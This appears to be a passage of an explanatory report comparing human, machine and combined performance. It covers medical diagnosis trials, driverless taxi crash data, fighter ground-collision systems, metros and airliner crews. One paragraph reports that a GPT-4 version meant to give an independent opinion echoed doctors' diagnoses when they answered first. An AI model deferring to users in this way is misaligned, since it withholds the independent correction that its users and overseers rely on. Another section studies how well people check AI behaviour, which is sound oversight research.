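There is very little evidence that methods for dividing work between people and machines prevent accidents. Grote and colleagues explain the reasoning behind KOMPASS but don't report accident or incident rates. Researchers have tried KOMPASS on a just-in-time delivery system in manufacturing, but only to see whether the method was workable. Dettling and colleagues state that nobody has yet built or tested a system using their approach. Bradshaw and colleagues argue mainly from examples and earlier research.

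SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes another method, intended for designers who are not experts in human factors. The designers examine the existing work, allocate functions between people and machines, and then assess the risks of the new design. The project's researchers refined the method while applying it to two cases. This suggests that designers can use the method, but it is not evidence that the resulting designs are safer.

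Some individual devices that check the crew, such as the ground proximity warning system, have much better evidence behind them, but their success does not show that a general method for dividing work is effective. The evidence on whether making automation transparent helps is mixed.

*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) recommends that organisations make these decisions openly and early, involve the people who will use the system, and base their choices on evidence. The last recommendation is hard to follow because there is so little evidence. A fair test would give design teams the same task, such as a cockpit assistant for approaches in bad weather, and have half of them use one of these methods. Ordinary crews would then fly with each design in a simulator, on routine flights and with faults the designers had not seen. The trial would need many design teams as well as many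 pilots, because with only two or three teams nobody could tell whether a better design came from the method or from the team's talent.

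## Do people and machines together outperform either alone?

Hardly anyone has tested whether a method for dividing work prevents accidents, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people and machines perform together. Whether the combination does better depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors get 70 per cent of diagnoses right on their own and 80 per cent with a computer's help, while the computer alone gets 90 per cent right. The computer has helped the doctors, but the hospital would get more diagnoses right by using it without them.

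Researchers call it human augmentation when a person and a machine together outperform the person alone. They call it synergy, or strict complementarity, only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. Augmentation is reason enough to install a machine where a person has to stay in charge anyway, for example because the law requires it. But anyone who argues for keeping a person in charge because it is safer has to show synergy.

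### When does it pay to overrule a machine?

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a person reviews every answer and has the final say. The person corrects a share d of the machine's 50 errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its 950 right answers. The number of cases the pair gets right is

950 + 50d − 950f.

Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and a person reviews its answers. Because there are 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones, the pair beats the machine alone only if the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects is more than 19 times the share of right answers the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of the errors gains 15 right answers, but if the same reviewer overturns just 2 per cent of the right answers, that loses 19, and the pair scores 946.

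| Machine's right answers in 1,000 | d must exceed | Errors the person must correct if f is 1% | Review cannot help if f reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 × f | More than 9% | 11.1% |
| 950 | 19 × f | More than 19% | 5.3% |
| 990 | 99 × f | More than 99% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 999 × f | Impossible | 0.1% |

As a machine improves, a human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of right answers. If the machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer adds between five and six right answers on balance. If the machine is right in 990, the same reviewer, working exactly as before, loses about seven. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot.

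These ratios are less demanding than they look, because the person only has to fix more answers than they spoil. Someone who changes just 20 of the first machine's answers, fixing 12 and spoiling eight, improves the result.

People are most likely to manage this when they know something the machine does not. A doctor who has just heard that a patient stopped taking a drug can correct a recommendation that assumes the patient still takes it, and leave the rest alone. People can also help without extra information if their errors differ from the machine's. If the two always fail on the same cases, d is zero, however good the person is.

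Mistakes rarely do equal harm, but the condition weights them equally. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, reviewing the 950-case machine reduces total harm when d exceeds 0.95 times f. A cautious reviewer can therefore make the pair safer even while lowering its accuracy.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

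On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better member alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and the pairs fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the pairs did better than the better member by 0.19, but this result rested on only 34 comparisons and could be chance.

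Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Pairs beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one study, people identifying birds scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In the same study, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That would explain the pattern, though they did not test it.

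In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mainly evidence about people reviewing machines. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular job.

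*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. It describes a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the averages. By October 2026 the system covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

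Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons went into that second figure, because most experimenters had not measured the AI alone. Most of this research therefore cannot show whether the person adds anything to the machine. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes. Two largely separate sets of studies gave the same pattern, which is reassuring.

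### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers at Lund University tested AI in routine breast cancer screening in a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

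Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the detection rate that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
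| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The university announced 12 per cent fewer of them with AI support, 82 compared with 93 without it. But the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial showed only that AI support did not make them much more common. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

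The MASAI trial is strong evidence of augmentation. It cannot show synergy, because no group of women had their scans read by the software alone. It also cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from marking them.

Radiologists and the software seem to miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* covers the version used in MASAI, which gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening. A radiologist who never looked at lower-scoring scans would therefore have missed about one in eight of those cancers. The software also gave its top score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, but this doesn't amount to a diagnosis because many healthy women get high scores too.

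Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used these differences more directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and any scan it scored high enough went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Hiding the AI's results protected the radiologists' judgement from automation bias.

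### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Other trials have made the comparison that MASAI lacked, though with written cases instead of patients. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, and half of them could consult the AI model GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results sobering for supporters of collaboration.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

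Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 doctors on 736 decisions about skin disease (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each doctor answered a question, saw the answer and source passages from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answer.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial of GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
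| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. The last figure in the table follows from counts that Chanda and colleagues published, which also give d and f. CORA was right in 644 decisions and wrong in 92. The doctors got 31 of those 92 right, so d was 34 per cent. They got 67 of the 644 wrong, mostly because they stuck to a mistake they had already made, so f was 10 per cent. For doctors assisted by CORA to outperform CORA alone, d would have to be more than seven times f, but it was only about three times f.

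CORA used a fairly weak model that a clinic could run on its own computers. When it used GPT-5 instead, it scored 93 per cent on a larger set of similar questions. At that score, d would have to be about 13 times f.

CORA showed doctors passages from its sources to help them check its answers. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started out right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the passages did not support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the passages did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages experimentally, but seeing a source that looks relevant may be enough to make a doctor abandon a correct answer.

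Doctors can also influence the AI, which makes it less likely to correct their mistakes. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases. When the doctor went first, it included all three in 48 per cent, although the AI was supposed to give an independent opinion.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues later added an April 2026 trial with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to *First, do NOHARM* (2025). In the trial, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI for cases based on real requests from general doctors for a specialist's advice. The AI improved the plans, but doctors using it still scored below the leading models alone. Those who consulted it sent an average of fewer than two messages per case and often left out good advice it gave.

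Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors and the AI as they had used it. So the doctors had something to contribute. But no doctor worked this way, and the scoring penalised omissions heavily, which favours combined plans.

Results like these have led some doctors to question whether doctors should supervise AI at all. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors who use AI at several kinds of mental work, including diagnosis. They made an exception for radiology because, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging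 down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cited the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. They also cited chess, where by 2017 programs alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. Two of the four have commercial interests in medical AI.

Critics reply that the tests are unrealistic. *Beyond autonomy* makes this point about AMIE, a Google system that did better than general doctors in simulated consultations. AMIE worked only in text, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for outcomes. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI had no overall advantage over doctors and did worse than experts. According to epocrates, 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence about current systems.

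The objection that written cases are unrealistic is stronger. Someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts matter. The doctor and the AI then read the same text, so the doctor loses the advantage of knowing something the AI does not. But written cases can also make doctors look better than they would in practice. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, which a busy clinic may not allow. The trials give doctors good reason to hesitate before overruling a strong AI on the basis of a written file, but they provide much less evidence about a doctor who has just examined the patient.

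### Mistakes that people could have corrected

People and machines can fail to benefit from working together even when their mistakes differ in useful ways. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions, many of which involved checking the behaviour of AI systems, such as spotting an unsafe plan. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer.

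The human groups were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and an AI model called Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors overlapped less with either AI model's errors than the errors of the two models tested overlapped with each other, so on these questions a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI would have been.

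Nobody found a reliable way to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules, based mainly on how confident the person and the AI were, in 260 combinations of tasks and methods. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the person or the AI, whichever was better.

They also tried giving people help before each answer. In one version, the AI model Gemini broke each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them. People's accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, about one percentage point above Gemini's own. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36 to 22 per cent.

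The average rose because people also made fewer mistakes on the questions Gemini got right. In terms of the override condition, d fell from 36 to 22 per cent, but f fell from about 22 to 11. This trade-off may be good if all errors are equally serious, but it is poor if the errors that go uncorrected are the dangerous kind. On one set of detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent.

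The researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI models did poorly on, so people had far more errors to correct than they would with a machine that seldom fails.

### Control in real time

A radiologist can ask a colleague to look at a scan again, and a woman with a suspicious scan has further tests before anyone treats her, but a pilot near the ground has no time for such checks. To correct a machine's error, the pilot must notice it, choose the right response and complete it in time. A pilot with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the one before, would correct only about half of the machine's errors.

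Automation errors are also much rarer in a cockpit. Doctors using CORA saw a wrong answer about once in every eight questions, which gave them good reason to stay alert. A pilot may go months without seeing the autopilot do anything dangerous, and people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them. Suppose the automation would cause an accident on one flight in 100,000. Pilots who prevented all of those accidents would still make flying more dangerous if they caused more than about one accident per 100,000 flights by interfering when the automation was right.

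In the inequality for removing people, aE > N + P, P includes accidents that pilots prevent by correcting the machine, and E includes accidents they cause by overruling it when it is right. The experiments with doctors are a reason to measure both, but the values of d and f for reading a case file cannot be used for an airline crew.

Some differences favour the pilot. The crew can smell smoke, look at a damaged wing or hear from the cabin that something is wrong, while the participants in most of these experiments had only the information on the screen. A needless intervention also often does little harm. If a pilot breaks off a sound approach, the airline usually loses some fuel and a few minutes, so intervening can be worthwhile even with many false alarms for each accident prevented.

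Other interventions are much harder to reverse, as when the crew of TransAsia 235 shut down their working engine. Designers can therefore let either the crew or the machine break off an approach, much as any of the three readers in ScreenTrustCAD could send a scan for discussion, but require both to agree before shutting down an engine. A machine with a faulty sensor could then block the shutdown of a burning engine, so the crew would still need a way to override it.

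## Where has taking people out of direct control improved safety?

The best evidence for replacing people comes from driverless taxis in ordinary city traffic.

### Fifty million miles without a driver

Waymo carries passengers in several American cities in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, the insurers' research institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Over 50.0 million miles, they counted 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. The 68 per cent reduction is about twice the one third that IIHS researchers projected in 2020 for cars that saw better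 than people and were never drunk or asleep, but took the same risks.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so the Austin result is very weak evidence about which is safer.

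Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it could include companies that publish no mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the ratio was one to one.

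### Building the human benchmark

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare because self-driving car companies and the police count different crashes. Until June 2025, US rules required the companies to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of the crashes that injure someone.

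Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by removing minor incidents from the driverless data. They read the companies' accounts and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, they kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

The result depends heavily on the filter. If the researchers had kept all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Keeping only the 25 they felt sure about would have reduced it to 0.5, or 88 per cent below the human rate. They made the cautious choice and included the doubtful cases.

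Waymo uses a different method on its safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook, and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50.0 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
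| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Minor injury crashes on the driverless side | Left out if a reasonable person would not have reported them | Counted |
| Unreported human crashes | Not added | Added |
| Area of comparison | Whole urban areas | Weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives |

Both comparisons leave out freeways. The location weighting is needed because crash rates are higher in dense districts. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, they average two. A taxi company that does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

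Estimates of Waymo's safety benefit in San Francisco vary widely with the human benchmark used. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across an urban area that includes Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's weighted benchmark, with unreported crashes added, is 6.71. San Francisco had the smallest overall reduction of the three larger cities in the insurers' study, but on Waymo's page it has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90 per cent.

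The correction for unreported crashes matters less. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, removing the correction cuts Waymo's overall benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo still had 55 per cent fewer injury crashes when its own broad count is compared with the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues. That comparison mixes cities and years, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage and doesn't create it.

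The two studies are not fully independent. Both use mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied, and two of the insurers' researchers had written a guide with Waymo staff on making such comparisons (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024, *RAVE checklist*). But if the crash rates were actually equal, Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage to show a 68 per cent reduction.

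The companies' accounts of individual crashes are a more realistic worry. Jang used a language model to identify from these accounts which vehicle hit the other. Judging by where the damage was, the automated vehicle hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang suspects that the way the companies described the crashes misled the model. It may also mislead human readers.

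### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the benchmark predicts, or about three crashes instead of 58. The company marks a crash's severity as unknown when it cannot get a police report in time. If three of those crashes were also serious, the reduction would fall to about 90 per cent, so the finding of a large reduction is fairly secure, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

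*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this is more deaths per mile than the national average of one per 80 million miles.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts different things. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national figure counts one death, but both cars were involved. A better comparison uses data from Teoh and colleagues, in which human drivers in the cities studied were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about three over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo was in two, but the difference could easily be luck.

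More miles make the comparison more reliable, but 271 million are still too few. At that human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's count of serious crashes is complete, at most three of its crashes were fatal, but even at the human rate there would be three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion miles. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, enough to make a large difference clear.

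Some of the deaths will provide little evidence about the software. In August 2026, for example, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

### What the critics say

Zipper sets out most of the objections. Henry Liu, who heads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, says that Waymo has driven mainly on slow urban streets and chooses what data to release. The benchmarks exclude freeways and adjust for location, but they do not match the roads exactly. In the insurers' study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

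Koopman objects that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there is nobody in the car to hurt. Jang found that 28 per cent of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers', and that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent less frequent, so empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit.

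Empty miles also add traffic. If Waymo's cars are empty for half their miles, the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. For passengers who would otherwise have driven themselves, that is still 64 per cent below the benchmark. Travel would have to increase a great deal to cancel the gain, although cheap and pleasant taxis might well encourage some extra trips.

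Koopman also thinks companies should restart their crash counts after each major software update, because an average over several years can hide a dangerous new version. He is right about the risk. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. But restarting the count every few months would leave too few crashes to analyse, so someone would need to test new versions in another way.

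Self-driving cars also make mistakes that people rarely make. Zipper mentions cars that drove into floodwater and through an active police scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the frequency of such mistakes should be compared with that of the human mistakes the cars avoid. That is the right test, and crash rates cover all the terms of the inequality aE > N + P. On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars clearly have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

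### The people who still help

Waymo's cars have no drivers, but they depend on many people. Engineers design and update the software, the company maps roads before the cars drive on them, and depot staff charge, clean and repair the cars. People also have to retrieve cars that get stranded. Across all the companies, Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, so damage doesn't explain the difference.

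Remote assistants respond when a car requests help. Waymo says they give the car information about unusual situations, while Zipper calls them remote backup drivers who occasionally take the controls. Advising a car about a blocked lane is very different from steering it, but the federal crash data do not separate the two. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's programme followed industry practice, but the journalist Junko Yoshida complains that nobody outside the company seems to know how many assistants there are for each car.

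On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco exposed this dependence. The traffic lights went dark, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. Missy Cummings suggested that remote operation may have played a part, and Waymo's explanation, published a few days later, supports that. Its software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. With so many signals out, the requests piled up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

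Human taxi drivers would each have handled their own junctions. Waymo's cars all relied on the same small group of people, so a problem that was trivial for one car became serious for the fleet. This shared reliance also means safety engineers cannot treat the cars' failures as independent.

Waymo has removed people from steering and braking. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the software has to respond alone because there is no time to consult anyone. Its record is strongest in such situations, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer between vehicles at junctions. People in an office now make some of the slower decisions, about scenes the software has trouble interpreting. This is close to Chialastri's division of labour, except that the person no longer sits in the vehicle.

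The crash figures therefore measure the software and its support staff together. To show what the software could do alone, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars request help and how often the response changes what they do.

### A fighter that takes control for a few seconds

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted many of its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from the pilot only briefly. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up in time, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and then hands control back.

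The designers made the system wait before acting because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and would switch it off if it kept interrupting them. An alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up before the system acts, and can override it.

Before the F-16 had an automatic ground collision avoidance system, flying into the ground caused about a quarter of the aircraft's losses and three quarters of its pilot deaths. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student over Arizona fainted in a hard turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the computer pulled the aircraft up.

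This case supports automatic control more strongly than the ground proximity alarms in airliners do, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The number of saves is less reliable than a crash rate, since someone has to judge that the pilot would not have recovered in time. Training, flying hours and earlier warning systems also changed over the years, so a before-and-after comparison of losses would overstate or understate the effect. But the mechanism is clear, and there is little doubt that the system saved the pilots who had fainted.

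The system does nothing for the rest of the flight. It shows that a machine should sometimes overrule a pilot, but not that aircraft should fly without a pilot on board.

### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have run since the early 1980s. In 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 kilometres of track. The control system tracks each train's position and keeps the next one at a safe distance, and if it loses contact with a train, the train brakes. Staff in a control room watch the line and talk to passengers, and others go out to deal with breakdowns.

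Train drivers have occasionally caused disasters that automated control should prevent. At Moorgate in London in 1975, a train ran into the end of a tunnel without slowing down, and 43 people died. Automated lines have also had accidents at the end of the track, but much less serious ones. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at its terminus and more than 200 people were hurt. In Yokohama in 2019, one set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring at least 14. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system had registered the change as complete. A driver would probably have noticed within a second or two that the train was going the wrong way.

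These accidents show that machines add failures of their own, but there are too few accidents to calculate a rate. The safety gained by removing the driver is also hard to isolate, because many driverless lines were new and had modern signals and glass platform doors that keep people off the track. The doors also work on lines with drivers. Chung and colleagues estimated in 2016 that platform doors had cut suicides at subway stations in Seoul by 89 per cent, and most trains there still had drivers. Paris fitted platform doors when it converted Line 1 to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, so even a before-and-after comparison of that line would mix the two effects.

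### Four generations of airliner

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations in its yearly accident statistics. The first, from the 1950s, had basic instruments and simple autopilots, and the second had better ones. The third, from about 1980, brought electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, from 1988, added fly-by-wire controls that prevent the pilot from stalling or overbanking the aircraft in normal operation. By Airbus's figures, the first generation had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth has roughly 0.1. The third generation's rate is two or three times the fourth's.

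The thirtyfold fall from first to last is poor evidence about automation, because over those decades engines also became far more reliable, and airlines adopted radar, better weather forecasts, collision warnings and crew resource management.

Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same recent years removes some of the other differences between them, because both fly in the same airspace with the same kind of training. But newer aircraft are more likely to belong to richer airlines with better maintenance and better airports. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since it pioneered the controls that define the fourth generation. It classifies the Boeing 737 MAX as third generation, so the two crashes that new flight control software helped cause count against the older kind of cockpit.

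Still, limits on stalling and overbanking have probably saved lives, since the fourth generation of aircraft has an especially low rate of accidents from loss of control, the type those limits are meant to prevent. But every generation had pilots on board, although crews shrank from three or more people to two while the accident rate was falling. The figures are mostly evidence that machines made pilots safer, as Chialastri would expect.

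### What the successes have in common

To take people out of direct control safely, designers need to limit either the place or the job. Waymo and the driverless metros run where the designers know the roads or tracks in advance and can stop the service when conditions change. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept away one of its cars, The New Republic reports. The flood was outside the conditions the car could handle. Fighters fly almost anywhere, so the Air Force's system relies on having a narrow task instead, and the physics of pulling up is the same everywhere.

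Having a safe state to fall back on matters just as much. A metro train can usually brake and wait, and a taxi can pull over. Pulling over is normally safe, but in October 2023 it made a pedestrian's injuries worse in San Francisco. A human driver had hit her, and she ended up under a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The car did not detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Stopping can also cause problems, as it did when stopped cars blocked junctions during the power cut. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so when the airspeed readings failed, the Air France autopilot could only hand the aircraft to its crew.

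People often confuse the data that developers need to build some machines with the data that everyone else needs to judge the result. Engineers did not need a huge record of past crashes to build the ground-collision system, because they could calculate and test the recovery manoeuvre. Judging a driverless fleet does require a record. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's taxis to draw any conclusions. Their cars may be as safe as Waymo's or much less safe, since one company's record does not show how safe another's cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies have no duty to publish their mileage.

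The last condition is a weak human baseline. Human drivers include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a machine has a lot of room to do better. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's insurance claims for injuries were 92 per cent below those of all drivers and 90 per cent below those of people in the newest cars, so its advantage is not only over people in older cars. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

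Metro drivers were already very safe, so automation could prevent few deaths. Cities had other reasons to automate, such as running more frequent trains. Airline crews are safer still per trip. An operator would need about 30 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that a pilotless airliner had fewer than 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights. That is more flights than all the world's jets flew in an average year between 2007 and 2016.

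## Should airliners fly with one pilot, or with none?

Many early jets carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Airlines later removed the engineer, which caused a long dispute. Both sides of the current debate about removing pilots draw on that dispute.

### The flight engineer

In August 1980, the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet, for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted three. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a three-man task force to review the decision.

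*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out the arguments for and against a third crew member in the cockpit. The union argued that a third person relieved the pilots when they were busy, helped them spot other aircraft and provided some backup if a pilot collapsed. It also thought automated systems were less reliable than their makers claimed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

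Its members unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They thought the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

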